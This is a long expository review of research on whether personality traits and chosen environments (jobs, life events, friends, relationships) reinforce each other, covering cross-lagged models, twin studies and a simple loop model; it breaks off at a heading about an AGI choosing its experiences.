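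Random-intercept cross-lagged models split each score into the person's own long-run average, called the random intercept, and a deviation from it on each occasion. Suppose Maya's extraversion scores are 58 at age 20, 60 at 24 and 65 at 28, while the average for everyone stays the same. Her own average is 61, so her deviations are −3, −1 and 4. The model splits scores for how sociable her job is in the same way. It then tests whether people whose jobs are more sociable than usual for them at 24 are more outgoing than usual for them at 28, holding constant their extraversion deviation at 24. In the same analysis, it tests the reverse path, whether extraversion deviations predict later deviations in job sociability.

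This model removes the effect of anything that differs between people but stays constant over time, such as upbringing or genes whose influence doesn't change with age. It also reduces the problem of late selection, because it accounts for a person's trait at the time of the job and not just years earlier. It requires at least three measurements of both the trait and the job, which neither Dunedin nor Iowa had.

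The method can still give misleading results when a cause changes over time, for example if Maya makes a new friend at 23 who both makes her more outgoing and finds her a sales job. Measurement error also distorts the results more, because it makes up a larger share of the small deviations than of the original scores. The time between surveys matters too, since surveys ten years apart may miss a change that a job causes within a year.

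The model may also remove some of the change that the corresponsive principle describes. If Maya starts selling phones before the first survey and never leaves, her job never deviates from its average, and the model treats any lasting effect it has had on her as part of her own average. The model could therefore miss a real but slow growth in the differences between people. So a positive result from such a model is fairly good evidence for the principle, but a null result is only weak evidence against it.

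Researchers have begun to apply models of this kind to work and personality. In *Longitudinal Stability of Work–Family Enrichment and its Association With Well-Being and Personality*, Kim, Shigemoto and colleagues (2021) used random-intercept models over two ten-year intervals to study personality and how much people's work and family lives benefit each other. *Effects of Chronic Job Insecurity on Big Five Personality Change* used a related model that also separates lasting differences from temporary ones. Over nine years, chronic job insecurity generally had no effect on extraversion or openness, but it seemed to affect other traits.

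Rossetti (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, used German data from 2005 to 2017 to study who joins an occupation, who leaves it and whose personality changes while they work in it. People with similar traits tended to join similar occupations.

Assigning people to jobs at random would remove selection, but it would be impractical and, because careers matter so much, unethical. It would be more practical to give people a personality questionnaire when they apply for a job, again soon after they start, and every year or so after that, including those who are turned down and those who leave. Researchers could then see whether a phone salesperson became more outgoing before starting the job or only afterwards.

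## Life events, relationships and friends

If experience changes traits, then marriage, parenthood, divorce and bereavement should change them as jobs do, because these events also alter people's daily lives. Psychologists have looked for such effects in surveys that follow the same people for years. The changes they have found are mostly tiny, and few strengthen the trait that led people into the event. Friendships in adolescence fit the corresponsive principle better.

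### Reviews of life events

Bühler, Orth and colleagues (2023), in *Life Events and Personality Change*, pooled 44 studies with 121,187 participants. The studies covered ten events, from starting a relationship to retiring, and compared people's personality scores before and after each one. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, analysed the original data from seven large surveys in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, with 196,256 participants. They compared each person's scores around the time of an event with their scores at other times, allowing for age-related changes.

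The table lists every significant effect that Bühler, Orth and colleagues found for a single event on a Big Five trait, in standard deviations, next to the result from the seven surveys. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.

| Event and trait | Bühler, Orth and colleagues | Haehner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First job, conscientiousness | 0.28 | 0.05 (any new job) |
| Marriage, openness | −0.18 | −0.05 |
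| Graduation, emotional stability | 0.16 | Not significant |
| New relationship, conscientiousness | 0.15 | Not significant |
| Birth of a child, extraversion | −0.10 | Not significant |
| Divorce, conscientiousness | 0.10 | −0.09, but in the year before |
| Unemployment, emotional stability | 0.10 | −0.06, but in the year before |
| Unemployment, conscientiousness | −0.06 | Not significant |

Haehner and colleagues tested these eight effects as predictions. Their main analysis confirmed two, even though about 12% of the participants were the same people as before. Both effects were much smaller than the earlier estimates. A new job raised conscientiousness by 0.05 standard deviations, which is half a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, and the rise was no longer detectable more than two years later. The earlier estimate of 0.28 came from only 612 people, and it may include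 some normal maturation because two-thirds of the pooled studies had no comparison group.

Across all the events, the significant effects on Big Five traits averaged 0.05 standard deviations. The typical effect must be smaller, because this average leaves out the many effects that weren't significant. Extraversion changed least, and starting a job had no detectable effect on it. But that result covers all kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show that selling phones had no effect on Maya's extraversion.

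Oeltjen and Kandler compared these two analyses with earlier reviews by Specht and by Bleidorn and colleagues. They found no effect that appeared in all four, but five appeared in at least three: people became more conscientious and less neurotic after starting work, more open and agreeable after a divorce, and more extraverted after starting a relationship. The last effect is doubtful, because Bühler, Orth and colleagues estimated it at 0.01, and Haehner and colleagues found a rise in extraversion only in the year before the relationship began.

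Several other changes came before the event. People became less emotionally stable in the two years before a partner's death, which makes sense if the partner was already ill. The fall in conscientiousness before a divorce is harder to interpret. A failing marriage may have made people less conscientious, or people who had become less conscientious may have been more likely to divorce. The second explanation would be the same late selection that complicates studies of work.

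### Different responses to the same event

Average effects could be small because people respond to the same event in different ways. Oeltjen and Kandler tested this with 623 people who answered questionnaires three times, about two years apart. The participants reported on 21 broad kinds of event, such as a serious conflict or a new stage at work, and up to three people who knew them well also rated their personalities.

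The effects of life events varied with people's age and sex, how long ago the event had happened, whether it had happened before and how they felt about it. For example, moving home was followed by greater openness only in people who moved repeatedly. But most effects appeared only in people's own ratings or only in other people's ratings of them. Only three effects on average trait levels appeared in both. People became less extraverted after a personal failure, and less agreeable after a mental illness or after repeatedly entering close relationships.

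Many of the rest were probably due to chance. The analysis included 1,260 coefficients for average trait levels alone. A count from the published table suggests that about 100 of them were significant, but about 63 would be expected to be significant even if events never changed anyone.

The corresponsive principle relies heavily on reward, so people's feelings about an event are most relevant to it. Participants who felt more positive about a new stage at work or in education became more extraverted afterwards, according to both themselves and people who knew them. De Vries, Spengler and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Development in Emerging Adulthood*, found something similar in 1,243 Germans aged 14 to 21. Leaving school or the parental home did not in itself affect traits, but changes in extraversion and emotional stability were related to how positive or negative the experience had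 been.

If Maya loves her first job and Ines hates the same one, the job could make Maya more outgoing and Ines less so. However, participants in Oeltjen and Kandler's study rated events only afterwards, so someone who had become more outgoing for another reason might have enjoyed a new job more as a result.

Researchers have not yet found a reliable set of factors that explains who changes after an event and who doesn't, according to *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes*, which reviewed 23 studies with 82,374 participants. Oeltjen and Kandler doubt that adding more factors will help much, because very specific findings would be less useful and unlikely to recur in another sample. For example, a finding that motherhood makes women less emotionally stable might be useful, but much less so if it applied only to women who married two years ago, have a certain sum in the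 bank and play tennis twice a week.

Personality may influence which events people experience more than those events change personality. Kandler, Overlander and Bleidorn, in *Do core motives differ from broad personality trait dimensions in their changeability*, studied 3,150 people aged 14 to 91, using 21 kinds of event and ratings from other people. They compared broad traits with core motives, such as the desire for growth or for self-protection. They concluded that the results pointed to selection effects rather than effects of the events. Motives were also better than traits at predicting which events people would experience, which makes sense if people choose their surroundings by what they want.

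### Relationships in three countries

Romantic relationships are a good place to look for a loop between personality and experience, since people choose their partners and are then affected by that choice every day. Bühler, Mund and colleagues (2022), in *A developmental perspective on personality–relationship transactions*, used national surveys from Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom to study six events: starting a relationship, moving in together, marrying, separating, divorcing and being widowed. In the German survey alone, 3,261 people married during the study.

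For each event, the researchers used the last personality questionnaire before it and the first one after it, usually four to six years apart. They counted a difference from other people before the event as selection, and a difference in how much scores changed between the two questionnaires as socialization.

When the researchers pooled the three countries, ten of the 30 combinations of six life events and five traits showed a selection effect, and three showed a socialization effect. Extraversion and openness accounted for eight of the ten selection effects. Extraverted and open people were more likely both to start and to end relationships. The link with ending relationships may be partly because the comparison groups for separation and divorce seem to have included people who had no partner.

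All the effects were small. The largest selection effects were 0.06, equivalent to a split of about 53 to 47 between more and less extraverted people. The three combinations with a socialization effect also had a selection effect, so they can be used to test correspondence.

| Event and trait | Selection effect | Socialization effect | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating, openness | 0.03 | 0.02 | Yes |
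| Marrying, openness | 0.04 | −0.02 | No, opposite directions |
| Moving in together, conscientiousness | 0.03 | −0.03 | No, opposite directions |

Open people were slightly more likely to separate, and separation was followed by a slight increase in openness. They were also more likely to marry, but marriage was followed by a decrease. Across all 30 combinations, the published selection and socialization effects correlate at about −0.3, compared with 0.87 for the equivalent correlation in the Dunedin study of work.

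The contrast is partly due to method. Traits aren't perfectly stable, so a group that starts out above average tends to drift back towards the average. Bühler, Mund and colleagues compared raw changes, which makes this drift look like a negative effect of the event. The Dunedin researchers held the earlier score constant, which allows for the drift but makes late selection look like a positive effect. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that relationships undo the traits that lead to them. Comparing raw changes could also miss maintenance. If marriage stopped open people from drifting back towards the average, their scores would change no more than anyone else's, and the researchers would find no effect.

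### Friends in adolescence

*Personality and peer groups in adolescence* followed 3,762 twins in Minnesota at ages 11, 14 and 17, though about a third joined only at 17. Teachers rated the twins' personalities, and the twins reported how many of their friends did things like breaking rules, stealing or using drugs, and how many got good grades or were popular. Because different people provided the two kinds of information, a twin's gloominess or boastfulness couldn't create a link between them by skewing both sets of answers.

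The table shows results from a random-intercept model. They indicate how strongly a twin's deviation from their own average on a trait at age 11 predicted having more antisocial friends than usual for them at 14, and how strongly having more of these friends than usual at 14 predicted deviations in the trait at 17.

| Trait | Trait at 11 → antisocial friends at 14 | Antisocial friends at 14 → trait at 17 |
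|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.26 | −0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Negative emotionality | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Extraversion | 0.00 | 0.02 |

As the corresponsive principle predicts, disagreeable, careless and moody children tended to acquire antisocial friends, and teenagers with antisocial friends tended to become more disagreeable, careless and moody. Extraversion played no part in either step. The coefficients for the other traits are large by the usual benchmarks. Late selection is also less of a problem with this kind of model than it was in the Dunedin study.

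But the pattern depends on timing. Antisocial friends at 11 didn't predict any trait at 14, and traits at 14 only weakly predicted friends at 17 (coefficients of −0.10 or closer to zero). The researchers suggest that most of the sorting into groups may already have happened by 14. Well-behaved friends seemed to matter less. All four traits at 11 predicted how many of them a person had at 14, but those friends in turn predicted a significant change only in agreeableness (0.15).

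Some of the selection may not have been the child's choice. Aggressive or moody children may end up with antisocial friends because other children reject them. Some of the apparent socialization could come from teachers, who might think less of a pupil because of his friends. Trouble at home could affect both a teenager's behaviour and his choice of friends.

The twin data help to explain the lasting links between traits and friends, but not the changes in the table. Genes accounted for all of the lasting link between negative emotionality and antisocial friends. They accounted for half of the link for agreeableness and a third for conscientiousness, and the rest came from surroundings that twins share. The same neighbourhood or family might make both twins less careful and give them friends who steal.

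Friends seem to influence personality less in adulthood than in adolescence. *Co-Development of Personality and Friendships Across the Lifespan*, a review of longitudinal studies, found moderate effects in adolescence and small or negligible ones from young adulthood onwards.

### Military service in Germany

When Germany had conscription, young men could do civilian service instead, so joining the army was partly a choice. Joshua Jackson and colleagues reported in 2012 that less agreeable men were more likely to enlist, and that they stayed less agreeable afterwards. Selection alone could produce that result, so the researchers matched recruits with men who had been similar beforehand but hadn't enlisted, and found that the recruits still ended up less agreeable than those men.

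The study therefore found selection, socialization and correspondence for agreeableness. Recruits also can't resign as easily as shop assistants, so men whom the army didn't suit were less likely to drop out of the comparison. But matching people on noisy scores leaves some of the original difference, as in the Australian study of promotion, so the army's effect may be smaller than it looks. Recruits may also have just gained less agreeableness than other young men, rather than becoming harsher.

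### Why events change traits so little

One possible reason is that the event labels are crude. In the seven surveys, "new employment" covered first jobs, changes of job and jobs after unemployment. Divorce may be a disaster for some people and a relief for others. The labels also don't specify which behaviour the new situation rewards, although correspondence should depend on it.

If the same event raised a trait in some people and lowered it in others, the average could stay the same while people became more different from one another. Oeltjen and Kandler looked for such changes in spread and found no clear pattern. Trait differences grew after some events and shrank after others. They warn that changes in spread are harder to detect than changes in the average, so their sample may have been too small to give a firm answer.

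Long gaps between questionnaires can also hide an effect that fades. In the studies that Bühler, Orth and colleagues pooled, the average gap was nearly two and a half years. Longer gaps went with smaller effects for marriage and other gains in people's love lives, but with larger effects for losses such as divorce, so fading can't fully explain why the measured effects are small. Haehner and colleagues looked separately at the first and second years after each event, and the effects were still small.

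Traits may be hard to change. In the same seven surveys, the significant effects of events on life satisfaction averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and satisfaction was 0.47 lower than usual in the year after a partner's death. The events mattered to people, and the surveys detected this. Self-esteem is usually less stable than the Big Five, but the significant effects on it averaged only 0.05, the same as for traits. Core motives were also about as stable as traits.

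Resistance to change is the best supported of these explanations, but the crude event labels probably matter too. The study of adolescents recorded what friends did over years of daily contact, and it found clearer effects than most studies that recorded only whether an event had happened. But adolescents' traits may also be easier to change, so comparing the two kinds of study isn't a fair test of whether the labels matter.

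### Selection compared with socialization

Outside work, the evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for socialization. The relationship study found ten selection effects and three socialization effects, and the study of core motives came to a similar conclusion. *The associations between life events and person‐centered personality consistency* (Wright and Jackson, 2024) also found selection effects for events such as marriage. It measured how consistent each person's overall pattern of traits was over time, using four datasets with 24,491 people.

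Some of this imbalance arises because selection is easier to detect. Researchers measure selection by comparing people's scores on one questionnaire, but they measure socialization by comparing how much scores change between two questionnaires, each with its own measurement error. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.70 and scores four years apart correlate at 0.60. The reliability of the change is then (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.25. A selection effect would appear at √0.70, or 84%, of its true size and a socialization effect at √0.25, or 50%. Selection would look about 1.7 times as strong even if the two effects were equally strong.

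Selection effects are also less certain than they seem, because a personality difference that precedes an event need not have caused it. For example, conscientious people might move in with their partners sooner because they have richer parents.

Correspondence has the least support. It appeared for three traits in the study of friends and for agreeableness in the German army study, but for only one of the 30 combinations in the relationship study. The friends and army studies both involved people in their teens or just out of them. Yet *Co-Development of Personality and Friendships Across the Lifespan* found that personality has its greatest influence on friendships in young adulthood, when friends no longer change people much. If so, personality's effect on friendships and friends' effect on personality peak at different ages, which would limit how far friendships can reinforce a trait.

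## When the loop amplifies a trait and when it keeps it steady

Selection and socialization can both occur without making people more different from one another. Maya's sociable job might make her more outgoing every year, make her a little more outgoing and then have no further effect, or help her stay more outgoing than she would have in a quieter job. The outcome depends on how strong the loop is compared with whatever pulls people back towards their usual level.

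### A simple model

The model below is an illustration, and most of its numbers are invented. It follows one trait in ten-year steps and measures both the trait and the environment in standard deviations from the average at age 17.

new trait = s × old trait + (1 − s) × set point + b × environment

environment = c × old trait

In Maya's case, the trait is extraversion and the environment is how sociable her job is:

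- The set point is the level she would settle at in an average job. It reflects her genes and anything else that keeps acting on her wherever she works.
- Persistence, s, is the share of her current extraversion that carries over into the next decade through habits and skills. The remainder, 1 − s, is the strength of the pull towards her set point.
- The selection effect, c, is how much more sociable a job she gets for each extra standard deviation of extraversion. It is close to zero in a town with one employer.
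- The socialization effect, b, is how much a more sociable job raises her extraversion over ten years.

Loop strength is b × c. Maya's extraversion stops changing when the new value equals the old one, and solving for that value gives:

resting value = set point × 1 / (1 − bc / (1 − s))

The fraction on the right is a multiplier. If it is 2, people end up twice as far apart as they would if their surroundings had no effect.

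The table shows three loops for Maya, who starts at her set point of 56 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Persistence is 0.6 in all three, close to the corrected correlations between traits at 18 and 28 in the Iowa study of work.

| | Weak loop | Strong loop | Runaway loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection effect (c) | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Socialization effect (b) | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
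| Loop strength (bc) | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Maya at 27 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Maya at 37 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 60.8 |
| Maya at 67 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| Resting score | 56.4 | 80 | None |
| Multiplier | 1.06 | 5 | None |

The weak loop, with effects about as large as those in the Dunedin and Iowa studies, adds less than half a point to Maya's score over her whole life. Even that may be an overestimate, because late selection probably inflated the effects found in those studies.

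The strong loop would eventually put Maya three standard deviations above the average, but each decade closes only 8% of the remaining distance, so she is less than halfway there at 67. In the runaway loop, bc equals 1 − s, so the job's influence cancels the pull back towards her set point and she gains 2.4 points every decade without limit. If the loop were stronger still, each decade's gain would be larger than the last.

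No real trait could grow like that for ever, since Maya can only talk to so many customers in a day. In *Unravelling the interplay between genetic and environmental contributions*, Kandler, Waaktaar and colleagues (2019) similarly find it hard to imagine neuroticism and bad experiences making each other worse indefinitely. A runaway loop would presumably weaken as people approached the extremes.

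### Maintenance in the model

The same loop can also maintain a difference that would otherwise fade. Suppose Maya's set point is only 50, and she scores 56 at 17 because of her aunt's coaching, which then stops. Without a loop, she keeps 3.6 of the six extra points after ten years and 2.2 after twenty. With the weak loop she keeps barely more, 3.7 and 2.3. With the strong loop she keeps 5.5 and 5.1. A loop strength of exactly 0.40 would preserve all six points indefinitely, but it would also make the trait gap between people with different set points grow without limit.

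A loop can maintain differences even when nobody's score is changing. Once everyone has reached their resting value, the spread of scores stays constant, but people would move back towards their set points if they lost their niches. Maya, after settling at 80 under the strong loop, would fall to about 70 within ten years of moving to an average job. A constant spread therefore shows that no loop is currently amplifying differences, but one may still be maintaining them.

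If the environment weakens the trait that led people into it, as therapy can with neuroticism, b is negative and the multiplier is below 1. With c = 0.5 and b = −0.2, for example, the multiplier is 0.8, so differences in neuroticism end up 20% smaller than they would otherwise have been.

Judging a loop from one job study is risky for two reasons. First, people choose other niches besides jobs. If Maya's friends, hobbies, partner and neighbourhood each form a separate weak loop, their strengths add up. Ten such loops would have a combined strength of 0.225 and a multiplier of 2.3. Second, b and s have to cover the same length of time. A persistence of 0.6 over ten years is equivalent to 0.95 over one year, and combining that yearly figure with the ten-year effect of a job would wrongly raise the weak loop's multiplier from 1.06 to 1.8.

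### Dickens and Flynn's model of IQ

The economist William Dickens and the intelligence researcher James Flynn published a model of this kind for IQ in 2001 to reconcile two findings. Family studies suggested that IQ was about 75% heritable, yet average scores had risen by 9 to 20 points in a generation, which is too fast for genetic change. If non-genetic influences account for only 25% of the variance, improving them by one standard deviation raises IQ by 7.5 points. A 20-point rise would then require the average environment to improve by 2.7 standard deviations, which seems implausible.

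*Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Dickens and Flynn, 2001) illustrates the loop with basketball. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than others plays a little better, enjoys the game more and practises more. She improves, makes the school team and gets coaching, which improves her further. Her small physical advantage has become a large difference in skill, most of which would be counted as genetic in a twin study.

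Dickens (2007), in *What is g?*, restates the model as two equations and extends it to several abilities. For a single ability, they amount to:

ability = genetic part + v × environment

environment = k × ability + outside influences

Substituting one equation into the other multiplies both the genetic part and the effect of outside influences by 1 / (1 − vk). Dickens assumes a finite solution, which for a single ability with a positive loop means that vk is below 1. The result is the same as in the simple model above, where vk corresponds to bc / (1 − s).

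The multiplier amplifies genetic effects most because genes are always present, whereas outside influences tend to come and go. In Dickens's example, a child learns basketball from an enthusiastic neighbour, but the neighbour moves away and the child's advantage gradually fades. In the simple model with the strong loop, help worth one point in a single decade adds one point and then fades, while the same help in every decade eventually adds 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 without the loop.

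The loop can also multiply changes that affect a whole generation, because these can last as long as genetic influences do. Flynn and Dickens add a "social multiplier", in which other people's improvement becomes part of each person's environment. When more people started playing basketball, perhaps because of television, everyone faced better opponents and had to improve to keep up. Dickens shows that the same reasoning applies to discrimination, where a small barrier can produce a large gap between groups. If a minority has less access to demanding activities, its members get less practice, which lowers their skills and reduces their access further.

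Rowe and Rodgers (2002), in *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means*, object that models like this typically imply large changes in the spread of IQ, yet the spread hardly changed while the average rose. The objection is strong if the loop became stronger. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 3, for example, would increase the spread by half. But if the loop's strength didn't change and everyone's environment improved by the same amount, the average would rise and the gaps between people would stay the same. The rise in average IQ is therefore compatible with a loop, but it isn't evidence that differences between people are growing.

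De Kort, Dolan and colleagues (2014), in *Can GE-Covariance Originating in Phenotype to Environment Transmission Account for the Flynn Effect?*, estimated the size of the loop from the IQ scores of Dutch twins tested up to four times between the ages of about 5 and 12. Their analysis of overall IQ used 261 identical and 301 fraternal pairs. By their estimates, the loop would multiply the effect of an improved environment by 1.57 for overall IQ and by 1.7 for non-verbal tests. However, a standard model without a loop fitted the scores equally well, and De Kort and colleagues present their estimates as plausible values, not as a thorough analysis of the data.

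### How a loop separates twins

If a loop multiplies genetic differences, fraternal twins should become less alike over time, but identical twins shouldn't. In *Phenotype–environment correlations in longitudinal twin models*, Beam and Turkheimer (2013) simulated this process with 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal pairs, giving each twin a trait score on five occasions. Genes, the shared home and each twin's own environment each initially accounted for a third of the variance. After the first occasion, each twin's own environment depended partly on that twin's previous score, with a coefficient of 0.10 or 0.40.

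| | Coefficient of 0.10 | Coefficient of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, identical twins | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.96 |
| Standard deviation, fraternal twins | 1.01 → 1.03 | 1.01 → 1.13 |
| Correlation between genes and environment within fraternal pairs | 0 → 0.08 | 0 → 0.42 |
| Heritability, from doubling the difference between twin correlations | 21% → 28% | 32% → 47% |

Fraternal twins grew apart because their genetic differences led them into different environments on every occasion. With a coefficient of 0.40, a genetic difference of one point grew to 1.4 points on the next occasion, then 1.56, and would have levelled off at 1 / (1 − 0.40), or about 1.67. Identical twins had no genetic differences to amplify, and most of each chance difference between them faded by the next occasion.

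Unlike Dickens and Flynn's model, Beam and Turkheimer's simulation applied the loop only to differences within pairs. If the loop affected everyone, two outgoing identical twins would stay similar to each other, but both would become more outgoing relative to the rest of the population. The spread across pairs of identical twins would then grow too.

The simulation also shows how a loop can mislead researchers. Beam and Turkheimer analysed their simulated data with a standard twin model that ignores the loop, and the model fitted well. But with a coefficient of 0.40, it estimated that genetic variance had risen from 0.37 to 0.70 and that the influence of the shared home had shrunk, although they had kept both the genes' direct effect (about 0.33) and the influence of the shared home constant.

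Beam and Turkheimer find a similar pattern in several studies of real twins, mostly of cognitive ability. In these studies, identical twins stay about equally similar through childhood, while fraternal twins become less alike. In a study of disordered eating, the correlation between identical twins was 0.08 higher at 17 than at 11, while the correlation between fraternal twin girls was 0.29 lower. A loop could produce this pattern, but so could genes that become active at puberty.

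A loop could also operate over days. *How nonshared environmental factors come to correlate with heredity* (Beam, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar model to 30 days of mood scores from female twins. It found that effects of mood on the environment could explain why heritability estimates fluctuated and why some non-genetic influences persisted. But moods change much more easily than traits, so a month-long loop in mood doesn't show that personality differences grow over decades.

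### Swedish twins in middle and old age

The analyses closest to a direct test for personality use a Swedish study of twins who answered questionnaires repeatedly from 1984 onwards. In *Personality change in late adulthood*, Beam, Sharp and colleagues studied neuroticism, extraversion and openness in 589 identical and 1,194 fraternal pairs. They expected a loop to explain why fraternal twins' scores diverged faster than identical twins', but it didn't. The differences within families seemed to come from each twin's own environment.

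In a 2024 conference abstract, Beam and Sharp instead report that the twins did not diverge. They favour maintenance (their "niche-picking principle") over amplification, but say that even maintenance generally plays a small part. Most of the variance came from stable genetic and environmental differences that existed independently of the loop.

*Person-Environment Transaction Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, a preprint about the same Swedish study, reports a more definite role for the loop, but only for some traits. The loop partly explained why differences in neuroticism and openness lasted in middle adulthood, and why differences in neuroticism and extraversion lasted in older adulthood. It is hard to see why the loop would stop maintaining differences in openness and start maintaining differences in extraversion as people age, so the traits involved may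 differ in another sample.

The three analyses differ on whether fraternal twins grew apart and how much the loop contributed, but none showed that it amplified differences. None included direct measures of the twins' surroundings, so the loop is inferred from patterns in the trait scores, much as in Beam and Turkheimer's simulation. Another process that produces similar patterns could therefore be mistaken for niche-picking.

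### New genetic influences in adolescence

Amplification seems more likely in adolescence, when personality differences are growing and teenagers are gaining control over their lives. Kandler and colleagues compared more than 3,000 German twin pairs aged about 11, 17 and 23. Average heritability across the Big Five was 37% at 11, 48% at 17 and 50% at 23. Genetic differences in extraversion, openness and conscientiousness were larger at 17 than at 11, and mostly stayed the same after that.

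A loop that multiplied existing genetic differences could explain this growth, but so could new genetic influences, such as genes that become active at puberty. To tell these explanations apart, Kandler and colleagues studied about 1,400 Norwegian twin families over three rounds of questionnaires, when the twins were on average about 15 to 20 years old. The twins and both their parents rated the twins' personalities, which reduced the influence of any one person's biases.

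The variance explained by the original genetic differences fell slightly, from an average of 0.17 to 0.14. If a loop were amplifying those differences, it should have risen each time. New genetic influences appeared for all five traits and made up for the decline. This also differs from the simulated loop, in which the same genetic differences mattered on every occasion.

Kandler and colleagues think the new influences probably reflect interactions between genes and circumstances that twins share, such as starting secondary school or leaving home. Suppose a new school makes some teenagers more outgoing and others less so, depending on their genes. Identical twins would respond alike, so the effect would look genetic even though nobody had chosen a niche. As the twins' circumstances changed, the effect could fade and new ones could replace it.

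The Norwegian study is limited as evidence against amplification because it began when the twins were about 15, and most of the growth in personality differences happens earlier. Also, some kinds of niche-picking could look like a new genetic influence. If Maya's conscientiousness got her a job that made her more outgoing, genes that had previously affected only her conscientiousness would begin to affect her extraversion. But that loop would involve two traits, so it wouldn't support the corresponsive principle.

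The study did find some amplification of differences that weren't genetic. Influences from the twins' own environments that first appeared at about 17 accounted for an average variance of 0.02 then and 0.05 by 20. Differences due to the twins' own environments grew for extraversion and neuroticism but shrank for agreeableness and conscientiousness. A small loop might be amplifying differences in extraversion and neuroticism, since a teenager who becomes more outgoing by chance can also seek out company. But the variance was small, and Kandler and colleagues didn't measure the experiences responsible.

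### Why personality becomes more stable

People's rank order on personality traits becomes more stable until early adulthood, which could be a sign that they are settling into niches. In *Comparing the Developmental Genetics of Cognition and Personality over the Lifespan*, Briley and Tucker-Drob pooled studies of 21,057 sibling pairs to find out how much genes and environments explain the increase in stability. They compared the results with those for 12,721 pairs whose cognitive ability had been tested.

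| | Cognitive ability | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability | Rises from about 20% in early childhood to nearly 70% by late adolescence | Falls modestly |
| What happens to early genetic differences | Mostly amplified | "Moderately maintained" |
| Age at which the same genes keep mattering | About 10 | Middle adulthood |
| Main source of rising stability | Genes | Each person's own environment |

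The correlation between genetic influences on personality at one age and those a few years later rises from about 0.5 in infancy to nearly 1 in middle adulthood. But heritability falls over the same period, so at every age genes contribute about 0.35 to the correlation between people's earlier and later scores. The contribution of each person's own environment rises from almost nothing in early childhood to about 0.33 in midlife, and accounts for the whole increase in stability.

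Briley and Tucker-Drob suggest that people's surroundings become more stable as they get older. A childhood group of friends may last a year and a university course four, but a career or marriage can last for decades. Maya's job may stabilise her personality because it lasts, but so would a lasting job she got by accident. Niches that people choose because of their genes would mostly count towards the genetic contribution, which doesn't rise. The increase therefore has to come from lasting environments that don't depend on people's genes, including those they chose because of traits they acquired through experience.

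Schooling may explain why a loop amplifies differences in ability but not in personality. Schools push all children in the same direction for years and give the most able harder work. Cognitive skills also build on one another, as when reading helps a child reason. No institution trains children in extraversion so persistently, and becoming more neurotic doesn't make someone more or less agreeable. Briley and Tucker-Drob suspect that if schools did train personality throughout childhood, personality might develop more like ability does.

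The evidence on heritability isn't entirely consistent. Kandler and colleagues cite a more recent meta-analysis in which the heritability of personality rose from childhood to early adulthood and fell only later. That pattern makes a loop in adolescence more plausible, although their own Norwegian results suggest a different cause for the rise.

After early adulthood, rank-order stability gives little sign that the loop gets stronger. The meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change* found little increase after 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) used two representative surveys and found that stability rises until midlife and declines in old age. Either result counts against a loop that keeps getting stronger, but neither rules out one of constant strength. High stability alone can't distinguish a loop from strong habits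 or fixed set points, because all three keep people in the same order.

### Whether people have set points

The simple model assumes that each person has a fixed set point, and this has some support. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) cites a meta-analysis by Anusic and Schimmack in which about 70% of the reliable variance in personality reflected lasting differences between people, while the rest was temporary. But someone who stays in one niche for decades also differs from others in a lasting way, so some of the 70% could come from a loop that has already stabilized.

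*Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan* pooled 229 studies with 230,492 participants and found that people differed at every age in how much they changed, most of all in childhood. These differences were larger over longer intervals, and the review concludes that they challenge set-point models. This pattern doesn't refute a set point by itself, since people who return to one slowly would also show it for a while. But set points may well move, for example after a lasting illness, and a loop would then multiply the new set point instead of the old one. Differences in how much people change don't show amplification either, because people can swap ranks on a trait while its spread stays the same.

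### What the spread of scores implies

The spread of scores is the most useful evidence about the loop's total strength because it reflects every niche, including those that nobody has measured. If everyone starts at their set point at 17, the strong loop would raise the standard deviation from 10 to about 13 by age 27, the runaway loop to about 14, ten weak loops together to about 12, and a single weak loop to about 10.2. Among the Minnesota twins, the standard deviation of negative emotionality barely changed between 17 and 29, which fits a single weak loop much better than the others.

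The Minnesota result isn't unusual. Kandler and colleagues review several studies of adults and find no systematic increase in the spread of any trait. If anything, people become more alike in conscientiousness. Both the German and Norwegian twins showed signs of this around the start of adulthood, when employers and families expect people to be reliable.

Childhood is the best place to look for a stronger loop. In the Texas twin study, the variance of extraversion was 74% higher at age 18 than at age 8, which makes the standard deviation about 32% higher. If a loop caused all of this growth, the simple model allows two explanations. A loop with a strength of about 0.10 could have reached its full effect by 18, or the strong loop, at 0.32, could have been running for only ten years. The strong loop would then increase the spread by another 22% between 18 and 28. But the spread levels off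 in adolescence, which favours the weaker loop.

For agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, whose variance grew by 17 to 30%, the same calculation gives a loop strength of only 0.03 to 0.05. All these figures are probably too high, because the calculation includes growth that could come from chance or from new genetic influences. The figure for extraversion is especially doubtful because, in two large samples of parents' ratings that Kandler and colleagues cite, extraversion was the one trait whose variance did not clearly grow during childhood.

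The evidence therefore fits maintenance better than amplification. A weak loop may slightly enlarge differences between people in childhood and adolescence and then help preserve them, but their stability seems to come mostly from habits, genes and other lasting influences. A runaway loop is very unlikely for the Big Five in ordinary adult life.

A stronger loop could still exist if pressure to behave like a responsible adult were offsetting it. This is plausible for conscientiousness but harder to believe for openness, since few people face similar pressure to be average in curiosity. The pressure would also have to match the loop closely enough to keep the spread roughly constant for decades, in several countries and for several traits.

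## What the loop implies for an AGI that chooses its experiences

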